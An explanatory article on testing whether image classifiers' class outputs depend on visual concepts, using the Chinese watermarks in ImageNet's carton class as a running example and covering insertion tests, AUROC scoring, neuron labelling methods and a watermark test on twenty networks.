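# Testing whether an image classifier's outputs depend on a visual concept

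## What it means for a class output to depend on a concept

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, called classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on pictures with known labels. Such a network can raise or lower its score for a class because of something irrelevant in the picture, such as a watermark across a photograph of a cardboard box. This dependence can go unnoticed for years because the network still gets most pictures right. Tests for it apply to a pre-trained network, one already trained on a large dataset, and check one class at a time.

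### From pixels to probabilities

A network receives a picture as an array of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, three per pixel. The simplest classifier in Stanford CS231n's computer-vision lectures (2025) multiplies those numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class to get a score for each of ten classes. A deep network has many layers between the pixels and the scores, and each layer computes new numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) divides such a network into an encoder, which turns pixels into a list of activations, and a head, which turns that list into a class. The division is useful here because the encoder's activations can represent a property of the picture that the head doesn't use.

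The last layer gives each class one raw score, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities in three steps, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists as exponentiating each score, summing the results, and dividing each by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

"Class output" here means either the logit z or the probability p for one class, as a function of the image, and a test has to state which one it uses. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. In the example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, the logit for "chicken" exceeds the logit for "cat" by 1.2, so chicken is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable. A watermark that raised every logit by 2 would therefore have a large effect on the logits and none on the probabilities. Conversely, the probability of one class can fall while its logit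 stays the same, because the logit of another class rose.

Researchers trained many of the networks they test this way on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled web photographs. The name usually means a subset used for a yearly competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Since 2012 that subset has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy (50 per class). Each image has one label. The classes include 120 dog breeds and many household objects, such as "carton".

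### Concepts, shortcuts and the carton watermark

A concept is a property that a person can name and judge present or absent in an image, such as stripes, a grassy background, or a watermark. Some concepts are part of what a class means, so it is fine for a zebra score to rise with stripes. Others only accompany the class in the training images, and a concept of this kind is called a shortcut when a model uses it.

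Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon in one of the other two corners. The training data therefore fitted a rule about location and a rule about shape equally well. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When they moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location.

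The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is an association in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Which features are irrelevant depends on the task, so the water behind a duck is a spurious cue for its species but a good one for its habitat. The survey also distinguishes correlations that hold in the world, such as waterbirds spending time on water, from those created by how the pictures were collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird photos.

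In ImageNet, the carton class is spuriously correlated with a watermark. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, report that many training images of cartons have Chinese characters across the centre, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. Anders, Weber and colleagues had already described this watermark in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), although Li and colleagues present it as newly found. Anders and colleagues also describe a second watermark, in Latin characters at the bottom right, which occurs in many classes. They suspect that cropping during training usually cuts it off. Cropping is less likely to remove the Chinese watermark, which is generally in the middle of the picture, as *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) also notes.

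Li and colleagues conjecture that the watermark came from the web, where photographs of cartons are often posted by the people who sell them. The way ImageNet was built fits this. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the collectors translated their search queries into Chinese, among other languages, and then paid online workers to confirm that each image contained the object. Those workers would have accepted a factory's watermarked product photo if it showed a real carton.

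Training adjusts the weights to make the given labels more probable, using any cue that helps. Networks also rely on some cues more than others. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on synthetic images in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. One feature was always much easier to read from the activations than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in an untrained network. In some cases, an easy cue suppressed a harder one that was more reliable. Similar strokes in the same place in many photos are plausibly an easier cue than the varied shapes of cardboard boxes.

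A correlation between a concept and a class in the training data makes a shortcut likely but not certain. Anders and colleagues trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit, so the correlation was equally available to all ten. Accuracy was 98 to 99% on clean images, but when they coloured every test image, it fell below 30% for five of the networks. The networks trained with coloured twos or coloured fours, however, seemed to have learned little or no association between the colour and the digit.

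ImageNet's validation set is little help in testing whether a network's carton output depends on the Chinese watermark, because none of its 50 carton images has the watermark, according to Li and colleagues. They give this as the reason that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classifies only 48% of cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all images. The explanation may well be correct, but 48% is 24 images out of 50, and some classes are harder than others. The complete absence of the watermark is less odd than it looks, because the organisers collected the validation images separately from the training images. If they had instead drawn 50 carton images at random from a training set where one in ten had the watermark, they would have missed it only about once in 200 tries.

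### Four claims

People who write that a network "has learned the watermark" may mean any of the following.

1. The concept is decodable: a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input can predict whether the image contains it.
2. A class output changes when somebody adds the concept to an image.
3. The change is large enough to alter the network's predictions.
4. The model uses the concept on ordinary images, where it occurs together with other things.

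A small invented network shows how these differ. It has two classes, goldfish and carton, and three activations between 0 and 1: *g* for goldfish features, *b* for box features and *m* for a watermark. The goldfish logit is 6*g*, and the carton logit is the larger of 8*b* and *km*, where *k* is a learned weight. For a clear photo of a goldfish, *g* = 1 and the other two activations are 0, so the carton logit is 0 and the carton probability is 0.25%. Pasting a watermark onto the photo raises *m* to 1.

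| Weight *k* | Carton logit after pasting | Carton probability after pasting | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25% | goldfish |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67% | goldfish |
| 7 | 7 | 73% | carton |

With *k* = 0, the watermark is perfectly decodable from *m*, but neither logit changes. With *k* = 1, the carton probability almost triples, but the prediction is still goldfish. With *k* = 7, the prediction changes from goldfish to carton.

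Even that last network may not use watermarks on ordinary images. Suppose every photo with a natural watermark shows a carton in full view, so *b* = 1. The carton logit is then 8 with or without the watermark. If some of those photos instead show a half-hidden carton, with *b* = 0.5, the watermark raises their logit from 4 to 7. Whether the network uses watermarks on ordinary images therefore depends on both the network and the images, and pasting watermarks onto goldfish photos can't establish it. A watermark could realistically have no effect on ordinary images because, as Anders and colleagues point out, artifacts of this kind almost always appear alongside genuine signs of the class. They expect the artifacts to have a weaker influence for that reason.

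In real networks, being able to decode a property does not mean that it affects the output. Hermann and Lampinen gave pictures of large letters built out of small letters to a randomly initialised, untrained AlexNet (an older image network). They could decode both the large and the small letter from its last convolutional layer with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing, although the network had not learned to use either letter to recognise anything. Training a network on one property made the others harder to decode, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

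Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same gap in a vision transformer that had learned to count black shapes perfectly. A vision transformer keeps a separate set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus an extra token from which it reads the final answer. To test which tokens affected the count, they copied a token from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the middle layers, a simple linear classifier could read the count from the answer token with about 90% accuracy, yet copying that token changed nothing. They tentatively suggest that other tokens were still adding information to it. Copying the token of a single shape in the middle layers did change the count, although the classifier could recover little of the count from such tokens. This is one model on one artificial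 task, but it is enough to show that a concept can affect the output even when a simple classifier fails to find it.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes reading a concept from testing its influence, using one direction in activation space to read the concept and another to vary it and see how the prediction responds. Neuroscientists had to make a similar distinction earlier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

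### Comparing groups of images and changing one image

There are two ways to look for a concept's effect on a class output. The observational way is to compare the scores of images with the concept and images without it. The other way is to intervene by adding the concept to an image or removing it, and compare that image's score before and after.

Observation is simple, but its results are easy to misread. The invented network with *k* = 0 ignores watermarks entirely. Yet if all the watermarked photos show cartons and all the others show goldfish, its average carton logit is 8 for the watermarked photos and 0 for the others, a difference due entirely to the cartons.

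Scores from internal layers can go wrong in the same way. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain artificial microscope artifact, so it could not have learned to treat the artifact as a sign of melanoma. They then examined the same network on test sets that contained the artifact, raising the correlation between artifact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets. The importance that a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activations) assigned to the artifact rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12% of the total over all the concepts and classes they examined.

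An intervention avoids this, because the carton or the goldfish is identical in both versions of the picture. For a class output *f* and an image *x*, the quantity of interest is

$$f(x \text{ with the concept}) - f(x \text{ without it})$$

and whatever the difference is, the edit caused it. The edit is not quite the concept, though. Pasting characters onto a photo also adds sharp edges and hides part of the object, and almost any visible edit will move the logits a little. Hence the need for a control, an edit as similar as possible that lacks the property in question, such as text of the same size in another script. There is a further limit, which Hu and colleagues stress: an intervention can establish that the output depends on something without establishing how. A carton logit that rises with Chinese characters might go through activations specific to such characters, or through box features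 that respond to any dense pattern of straight strokes.

Observation still has the advantage of using real images, in which the concept appears where it naturally occurs. For concepts that nobody can convincingly add to an image or remove from one, observation may be the only starting point.

### The order of a test

A test begins with choosing a concept and a control. "Watermark" is too broad a concept, because Chinese characters, Latin letters and a logo in the corner are different concepts, and a network may respond to one and not the others.

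For an insertion test, which adds the concept to existing photos, the tester next prepares pairs of images, each photo with and without the addition. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) made such pairs to test twenty networks, and Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a watermark on every image. The tester then runs all the images through the network and records the output for every class of interest, which should include classes with no obvious connection to the concept.

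The records then have to be combined into a score, and the choice of score matters because very different effects can have the same average. A logit that rises by 0.1 on every image has the same average change as one that rises by 10 on one image in a hundred. The small rise separates the two sets of images weakly but consistently, and may never alter a prediction. The large rise probably changes the prediction for the one image it affects.

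Finally, the tester judges whether the score exceeds the control's by enough to matter, and which of the four claims it supports. A high score from watermarked goldfish is good evidence that the carton output responds to watermarks. The tester needs photographs of cartons to learn how much the factory names contribute when the network classifies an actual carton.

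## Scoring how well a class output separates images with and without the concept

An insertion test produces two lists of outputs for each class, one from the clean photos and one from the watermarked copies. One way to summarise them is to measure how well the class output separates the two groups, meaning how reliably it is higher when the watermark is present. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It works on any two lists, whether or not they come from the same photos, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold for what counts as a high logit.

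### Counting pairs of images

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, define AUROC by counting, as part of a method called INVERT that matches neurons to concepts. Pair every image without the concept with every image that has it. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher output:

$$A = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (x, y) \text{ with } f(x) < f(y)}{n_0 \, n_1}$$

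Here *x* runs over the *n*₀ images without the concept and *y* over the *n*₁ images with it.

Suppose the carton logits of four clean photos are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a watermark adds 0.2 to each. AUROC compares each watermarked photo with all four clean ones, not only with its own original, which gives 16 pairs. The watermarked logit 1.2 exceeds one clean logit, 2.2 exceeds two, 3.2 exceeds three and 4.2 exceeds all four. The watermarked photo therefore has the higher logit in 10 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625.

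AUROC is named for the area under a curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold above which images are called "watermarked", and plots the share of watermarked images caught against the share of clean images caught by mistake. Lowering the threshold step by step traces the curve, and the area under it equals the share of pairs won. The count of wins (10 in the example) is the Mann-Whitney *U* statistic, so AUROC is *U* divided by the number of pairs. Software computes *U* from ranks, which is faster than comparing pairs. In the example, the watermarked logits rank 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of eight, from lowest to highest. These ranks add up to 20, and subtracting 10, the smallest possible sum of four ranks, gives *U* = 10.

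An AUROC of 1 means every image with the concept scores higher than every image without it. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. An AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every image with the concept scoring lower than every image without it. Comparing AUROCs from different papers requires checking which group is supposed to score higher, because some, such as the Spurious ImageNet benchmark, use the reverse direction.

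For their watermark test in *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues wanted a score that treats 0 and 1 alike, and defined differentiability as

$$d = \max(A,\ 1 - A)$$

*Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* uses the same maximum for gene measurements because flipping the sign of a measurement turns *A* into 1 − *A*. Differentiability is reasonable for testing whether a neuron carries any information about watermarks. For a class output, it discards the direction of the effect, which matters because a carton logit that falls when a watermark appears needs a different explanation from one that rises. Differentiability is also biased upward, since chance can only push it above 0.5. With 50 unrelated images in each group and no effect, its average is about 0.55. It is better to report *A* and use *d* only for sorting.

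As written, the formula above gives no credit when two outputs are equal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives half a point for a tie, as does *StAR*, a tool for comparing these curves. Half a point is the right choice because a watermark that changes nothing should score 0.5. In that case, the example compares the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with itself. Without credit for ties, the score is 6 out of 16, or 0.375, which wrongly suggests that the watermark lowered the logit. Half a point for each of the four ties raises it to 8 out of 16, or 0.5.

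How ties are counted hardly matters with hundreds of photos and finely graded logits, but it matters a lot for hidden neurons that output exactly zero on most images. Suppose a neuron is zero on 90% of the images in both groups and has nothing to do with watermarks. The strict count gives it an AUROC of 0.095 and so a differentiability of 0.905, which would make it look like a strong detector of missing watermarks. With half-credit, both are 0.5. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* notes that sorting scores into categories creates ties. Rounding does too, and many probabilities stored with few digits can end up at exactly 0 or 1.

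### Paired and unpaired scores

The example's score of 0.625 looks weak, even though the watermark raised the logit of every photo. The table shows the scores for other shifts.

| Added to every logit | AUROC | Photos whose logit rises | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 100% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.8125 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 4 |

AUROC is an unpaired score: it depends only on the two lists, and not on which watermarked photo came from which clean one. What it measures is the size of the shift relative to the ordinary spread of logits between photos. If the logits in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the watermark adds δ to all of them, then

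$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a shift of 0.18 standard deviations, 0.75 to about 0.95, and 0.95 to about 2.3.

AUROC can also make a trivial effect look large. If the four clean logits were 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, adding 0.05 to each would give a perfect AUROC of 1. If the other classes' logits didn't change, the odds of the class would rise by only 5%.

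An insertion test produces matched pairs, so the tester can also look at the change in each photo. The share of photos whose logit rises is easy to understand but doesn't show how large the changes are. The mean difference measures their size in logits, but a few extreme photos can dominate it. The signed-rank test takes size into account while limiting the influence of extreme photos. It ranks the changes by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the increases, and compares the sum with what random signs would produce. It assumes the changes are spread symmetrically around their centre.

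Paired measures are far more sensitive than unpaired ones to small, consistent effects. Suppose the example had ten photos with logits 1 to 10, and each logit again rose by 0.2. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.002, because only 2 of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs are this extreme (all rises or all falls). The unpaired measures show little difference, with an AUROC of 0.55 and a Mann-Whitney p-value of about 0.7.

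Large effects can cancel out in both kinds of score. Suppose the watermark changes the logits of four photos from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 4, 3, 2, 1. Every logit changes, by an average of 2 in absolute value, but the AUROC is 0.5, half the logits rise, and the mean difference is 0. A histogram of the changes or the mean absolute difference would reveal the effect.

For matched photos, the paired differences should therefore come first. AUROC is still useful for natural images, which have no matched copies, and for comparing networks whose logits have different scales. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues had matched copies of 998 photos and reported the unpaired AUROC. A high score in their test means the watermark's effect is large compared with the normal variation between photos, but a score near 0.5 doesn't rule out a small rise in the class output for every photo.

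### When all the logits rise together

Paired and unpaired scores computed on raw logits share a more serious problem. They increase when all 1,000 logits rise by the same amount, even though softmax then gives the same probabilities. If a watermark adds 1.5 to every logit, and the clean logits of each class are spread out like the four in the example, every class has an AUROC of 0.81, a rise in 100% of photos and a mean difference of 1.5. The tester would report that all 1,000 classes depend on watermarks, although the watermark doesn't change the network's predictions.

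A shift identical in every class is unlikely in practice, but a partly shared one is quite plausible. Training acts on the probabilities, so it does little to hold the common level of the logits steady. A busy pattern of strokes that excites many neurons could easily raise that level. The median AUROC over all classes provides a quick check. If it is well above 0.5, a shared rise probably contributes to many of the individual scores.

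There are two simple remedies. One is to centre the logits, which means subtracting the average over all *K* classes from each:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} z_j$$

The other is to use the log-odds of the class:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = z_i - \log\sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_j}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the centred logits nor the log-odds, but the two scores can disagree. For example, if a watermark covers part of a goldfish and lowers the goldfish logit by 3 while the other 999 logits stay the same, the centred carton logit rises by only 0.003. The carton log-odds can rise by almost 3, because goldfish was the main competitor. Log-odds are better for testing whether the watermark makes "carton" a more likely answer, and centred logits are better for testing whether the carton output itself responds to the watermark. However, a fall in the logits of hundreds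 of irrelevant classes would also raise the centred carton logit.

Log-odds rise with probability, so both rank the images in the same order and give the same AUROC. Log-odds are more useful for mean differences, because a change from 0.01% to 1% counts for less than a change from 50% to 52% when the means are taken over probabilities.

Bykov and colleagues computed their watermark scores from raw logits, which can rise across classes together. They also added text in other scripts to the same photos, which gives some protection against mistaking such a shared rise for a response specific to one class. A shared rise caused by any text would also appear with the other scripts, but they would not help detect one caused only by Chinese characters.

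### Significance and effect size

Even a useless output rarely gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If there is no effect and all the images are independent, the standard error (the typical distance from 0.5 due to chance) is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_0 + n_1 + 1}{12\, n_0 n_1}}$$

With 998 images in each group, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.013. In the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, an AUROC is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5, so even an AUROC of about 0.525 is significant.

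Testing every class of an ImageNet network takes 1,000 tests, and at a 5% significance level about 50 classes would pass by luck alone. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold for each class to about 4 standard errors, or an AUROC of about 0.55. Testing every class of twenty networks raises it to about 0.56.

These figures assume that the images in the two groups are independent, and in an insertion test they are not. A photo with a high carton logit will usually still have a high one after somebody adds a watermark. The two groups therefore contain the same easy and hard photos, and much of the luck in choosing them cancels out. For *n* matched photos whose two sets of logits have a rank correlation of ρ, the standard error under no overall shift is roughly

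$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{6n}}$$

With ρ = 0 this gives the same 0.013 as before. With ρ = 0.9, a plausible value for a small watermark, it gives 0.004, and an AUROC of 0.508 would be significant at the 5% level. So the ordinary Mann-Whitney test is conservative here, and its main fault is that it can miss real effects.

A signed-rank test accounts for this when testing whether the logits changed. To get a valid margin of error for the AUROC, the tester can use a bootstrap by drawing 998 photos at random with replacement, keeping both versions of each photo together, recomputing the AUROC, and repeating the process a few thousand times. The covariance formula in *StAR* accounts for several classifiers scoring the same individuals, which helps when comparing the carton and goldfish outputs on one set of images. But it treats the positive and negative individuals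 as unrelated, so it doesn't account for the pairing between watermarked and clean copies of a photo.

A significance test is easy to pass with many photos, because the p-value depends on the number of photos as much as on the network. With enough of them, even the slight disturbance from a harmless edit will be significant in nearly every class. For example, with 50,000 images in each group, an AUROC of 0.504 is significant by the unpaired test, although it corresponds to a shift of less than 0.02 standard deviations.

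The tester needs a separate threshold for effect size, preferably chosen before seeing the results. A fixed cut-off such as *d* > 0.95 is arbitrary and excludes even shifts of two standard deviations. A better threshold is the control edit's score plus a margin. If Latin text gives the carton output an AUROC of 0.60, then 0.62 for Chinese text is a minor finding, even if its p-value is very small.

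### Using AUROC to label neurons

INVERT reverses the test by taking one neuron and looking for the concept with the highest AUROC, rather than taking one concept and scoring every output. For ImageNet networks, Bykov and colleagues used the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, such as "truck", as candidate labels. INVERT can also combine labels with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so it keeps the few best labels at each step and extends only those.

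Methods for labelling neurons can be checked on a classifier's outputs, because the correct label of an output neuron is its class, while that of a hidden neuron is usually unknown. In the 2023 experiments, INVERT found the right class for 73.2% of ResNet18's outputs, 82.2% of GoogLeNet's and 86.9% of DenseNet161's. Network Dissection, an older method that measures how far a neuron's activation map overlaps with an outline of the concept, found it for between 19% and 20% of outputs on all three. This gap exaggerates the difference between the methods, because a class output is a single number per image, with no map to compare, and the outlines were only rectangles around the objects. On two networks that label individual pixels, which suit Network Dissection, it scored 95.06% against INVERT's 98.77% on one, and both methods scored 95.24% on the other.

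INVERT gave the wrong label to more than a quarter of ResNet18's outputs, because for each of these outputs another label had a higher AUROC than the class it was trained to recognise. A high AUROC shows that an output responds to a concept, but not that the concept is the best description of the output.

The label INVERT gives a neuron depends on the list of candidates. INVERT first labelled neuron 154, in the layer just before ResNet18's logits, "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the data. The same neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", which had not been on the list before, with an AUROC of 0.99.

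That 0.99 shows only that the watermark can be detected from the neuron, not that the neuron affects the carton class. In ResNet18, however, each logit is a weighted sum of the neurons in this layer plus a constant, and neuron 154 has one of the three largest weights for "carton", as does a neuron that INVERT labels "box". An increase in neuron 154 therefore raises the carton logit unless other neurons offset it.

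Bykov and colleagues also report p-values for INVERT's labels, which need the same caution as the p-values for 1,000 classes because the program picks the best of many labels before the test. For a neuron that outputs pure noise, with 50 validation images per class, the standard error of a single class's AUROC is about 0.04. The best of 1,000 classes would typically reach 0.63, with an uncorrected p-value near 0.001. The 5% level they use is therefore too lenient. This probably affects their main examples little, since their AUROCs above 0.9 are far higher than noise would produce.

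### Rare concepts and later evaluations

AUROC is a share of pairs, so it doesn't depend on how common the concept is. This helps when comparing data sets, but a high score can be misleading when the concept is rare. If 50 images out of 50,000 have a watermark and the AUROC is 0.99, each watermarked image still has, on average, about 500 clean images ranked above it.

In INVERT's search, the same property favours narrow labels. Neuron 88 of ResNet18 has an AUROC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover at least 1%, the highest-scoring label was "public transport or motor vehicle, but not car", with an AUROC of 0.82. The broader label may well describe the neuron better, despite its lower score.

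Oikarinen and colleagues later tested this weakness. They took neurons with a known or best-matching concept, randomly deleted half of the concept's labels, and checked whether a score fell, as it should when the description becomes too narrow. INVERT's version of AUROC fell noticeably for only 53% of neurons on average, and for only 21% of the outputs of one vision transformer.

The arithmetic explains why. Take a perfect neuron that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, with the concept in a fraction γ of the images. Deleting half the labels moves γ/2 of the images into the "without" group, where they tie with the remaining positives. With half-credit for ties, the AUROC drops from 1 by

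$$\frac{\gamma}{4 - 2\gamma}$$

For a concept that appears in half of the images, the drop is about 0.17. For a concept that appears in one in a thousand, as each ImageNet class does, the drop is 0.00025, too small to notice. In the opposite test, which added false labels at random, INVERT's score fell for almost every neuron.

Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues compared, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation was also the best at identifying the right description for neurons whose function is known. Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to every activation, so it would be a poor choice for raw logits.

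*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares labelling methods by giving each label to an image generator and checking whether the neuron responds more to the generated pictures than to ordinary photos. It reports AUROC and the difference in mean activation, divided by the standard deviation of the ordinary photos' activations. INVERT had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in five of six settings, but CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches images with text, had the highest mean difference in five of the six. Kopf and colleagues, who include some of INVERT's developers, note that INVERT may have an advantage on AUROC because it selects its labels by that measure.

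*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.82 for INVERT and 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect on a different set of networks. Its own method, in which a language model proposes new labels and refines them over several rounds, reached 0.95. This method uses the same image generator as the benchmark, which helps it somewhat, but it stayed ahead with a different generator. INVERT's 2023 results are no longer the best available, but AUROC remains in use. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports it alongside mean activation and a correlation score, because a neuron with a high mean activation for one label may respond just as strongly to many others.

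Zaigrajew and colleagues decided against using AUROC to guide their own search because it "frequently saturates". Once images with the concept score higher than images without it in nearly every pair, a wider gap between their scores can barely raise AUROC. In *CoSy*, for example, the average AUROC for the true labels of output neurons was 0.98 or 0.99 in all four networks, while the scaled mean difference ranged from 6.5 to 13.1.

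Rarity is less of a problem in an insertion test, where half of the images have the concept and the tester knows which ones. A different form of the bias towards narrow descriptions remains. The AUROC for Chinese factory names would also be close to 1 if the carton output responded to any dense strokes, so the tester still needs the control edits.

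## The watermark test on twenty ImageNet networks

Bykov and colleagues presented *Mark My Words* at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. At the time, people generally thought that the Chinese watermarks in ImageNet affected only the carton class. Bykov and colleagues pasted Chinese text onto photos to find out which other classes it affects, and used three other kinds of text as controls. The test is easy to repeat because it needs no training and only a small set of photos. It is also easy to improve, because the controls differ from the Chinese text in more than the script.

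### How DORA found the first suspects

The test grew out of an earlier method for finding units that have learned something odd, without knowing in advance what the odd thing is. (A unit is a single neuron, or a channel of a convolutional layer averaged over the picture.) Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, start from noise and adjust a picture step by step until one unit responds strongly to it. They make a few such synthetic pictures for every unit in a layer, show them to the whole layer, and record how strongly each unit responds on average. Each unit *i* then has a list *r*ᵢ of the layer's responses to its pictures, and the distance between two units is

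$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A standard outlier detector then flags the units that lie far from the rest.

In ResNet-18, the layer before the logits has 512 units, and the detector flagged about 1% of them. One of these was neuron 154, which INVERT later labelled "Chinese text". Its synthetic pictures were full of marks resembling Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues then pasted random Chinese characters onto ImageNet photos, and the neuron's activation separated the watermarked photos from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.94. They found similar units in MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121.

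The method can miss relevant units. It flagged a unit for Latin text in DenseNet-121 only when the search covered the top 3.5% of outliers rather than the top 1%. The paper also points out that if a large share of the units responded to watermarks, those units would no longer be outliers.

DORA also produced a list of suspect classes. When Bykov and colleagues fed the synthetic pictures from neuron 154 and its neighbours back into ResNet-18, the network often classified them as "carton", "swab" (a mop), "apron", "monitor" or "broom". The "broom" and "safe" logits were also unexpectedly close by their distance measure, and they found that natural photos with high values for both logits had watermarks in common.

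This is a good way to get hypotheses, but the synthetic pictures are weak evidence about photographs. The program optimises them to excite a unit, possibly far more than a real watermark would. The natural photos of brooms and safes are better evidence, but Bykov and colleagues show only four of them. *Mark My Words* tested every class on photographs.

### The procedure

The test has five steps.

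1. Take 1,000 sample photos from ImageNet, one per class, and remove the two that already have Chinese watermarks (a carton and a terrapin). This leaves 998.
2. Make four watermarked copies of each photo, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi letters and Arabic numerals. Each watermark is a random string of seven symbols, drawn from the 20 most common in the script or from the ten digits. The font size is 30, the photo is 224 by 224 pixels, and the position is random as long as the whole string is visible.
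3. Run the clean photos and the copies through each network, and record all 1,000 logits and the activations of the layer before them.
4. For each class, network and kind of text, compute the AUROC between the 998 clean photos and the 998 watermarked ones.
5. Average each class's AUROC over the networks, and rank the classes.

The twenty networks include four ResNets, four VGGs, three DenseNets and two vision transformers (ViT and BEiT). The other seven are AlexNet, GoogLeNet, Inception V3, ResNeXt, WideResNet, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2. The test produces 80,000 AUROCs for the classes but takes little compute. It needs about 100,000 single-image forward passes, the same number as running two networks on the ImageNet validation set.

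The strings are random because the test is meant to detect a response to characters, not to particular words. This matters most for networks trained on pairs of images and captions, such as CLIP, which can respond to what a word means. A CLIP network might raise its score for "church" when somebody writes "church" on a photo of a goldfish, but it would then be responding to the word's meaning, which is a different concept from a watermark.

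Having one photo per class makes the set varied, but nearly all the scores for any class then come from photos of other things. The "broom" AUROC compares 998 clean and 998 watermarked photos, and only one photo in each group shows a broom. No photo shows a carton, because the carton photo was one of the two removed, so the test doesn't measure how text affects the "carton" score of an actual carton.

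The description leaves out the font, colour and opacity of the text, which could affect the results. In DORA, which used the same method for Chinese text, neuron 154 had the highest AUROC in its layer, 0.94. *Mark My Words* reports that several units in the same layer of ResNet-18 have a differentiability above 0.95. The two results are compatible if those units activate less on images with Chinese text, since differentiability counts an AUROC of 0.04 as 0.96. Otherwise, some setting or the random strings must have differed between the two papers. Anyone repeating the test should publish the watermarked images, or the code and random seed that produced them.

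### Which classes responded

Chinese text gave much higher scores than the other three kinds. Bykov and colleagues single out the classes "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", the first three of which were already on DORA's list. For the other kinds of text, the highest-scoring classes were obviously connected with writing, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

They also found classes at the other end of the ranking whose logits consistently fell when Chinese text appeared. They describe these classes as detecting the absence of the watermark, and did not find this effect for the other kinds of text.

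Ordinary training could produce such classes. Suppose a unit *m* responds to watermarks, and each class *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ on it. When the network trains on a photo of class *c*, the usual training rule changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,m$$

where η is the step size, *p*ᵢ is the probability the network gives class *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct class *c* and 0 for all others. A watermarked carton therefore raises the carton weight and lowers every other weight, and it lowers them most for the classes that the network confuses with cartons. If this is the cause, the lowest-scoring classes should be ones that look like cartons, or like other objects with many watermarks, but rarely have watermarks themselves. A different explanation is that some logits respond to smooth areas, such as open sky, and any dense text breaks these up. Comparing the training photos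 of the lowest-scoring classes would help to decide between them.

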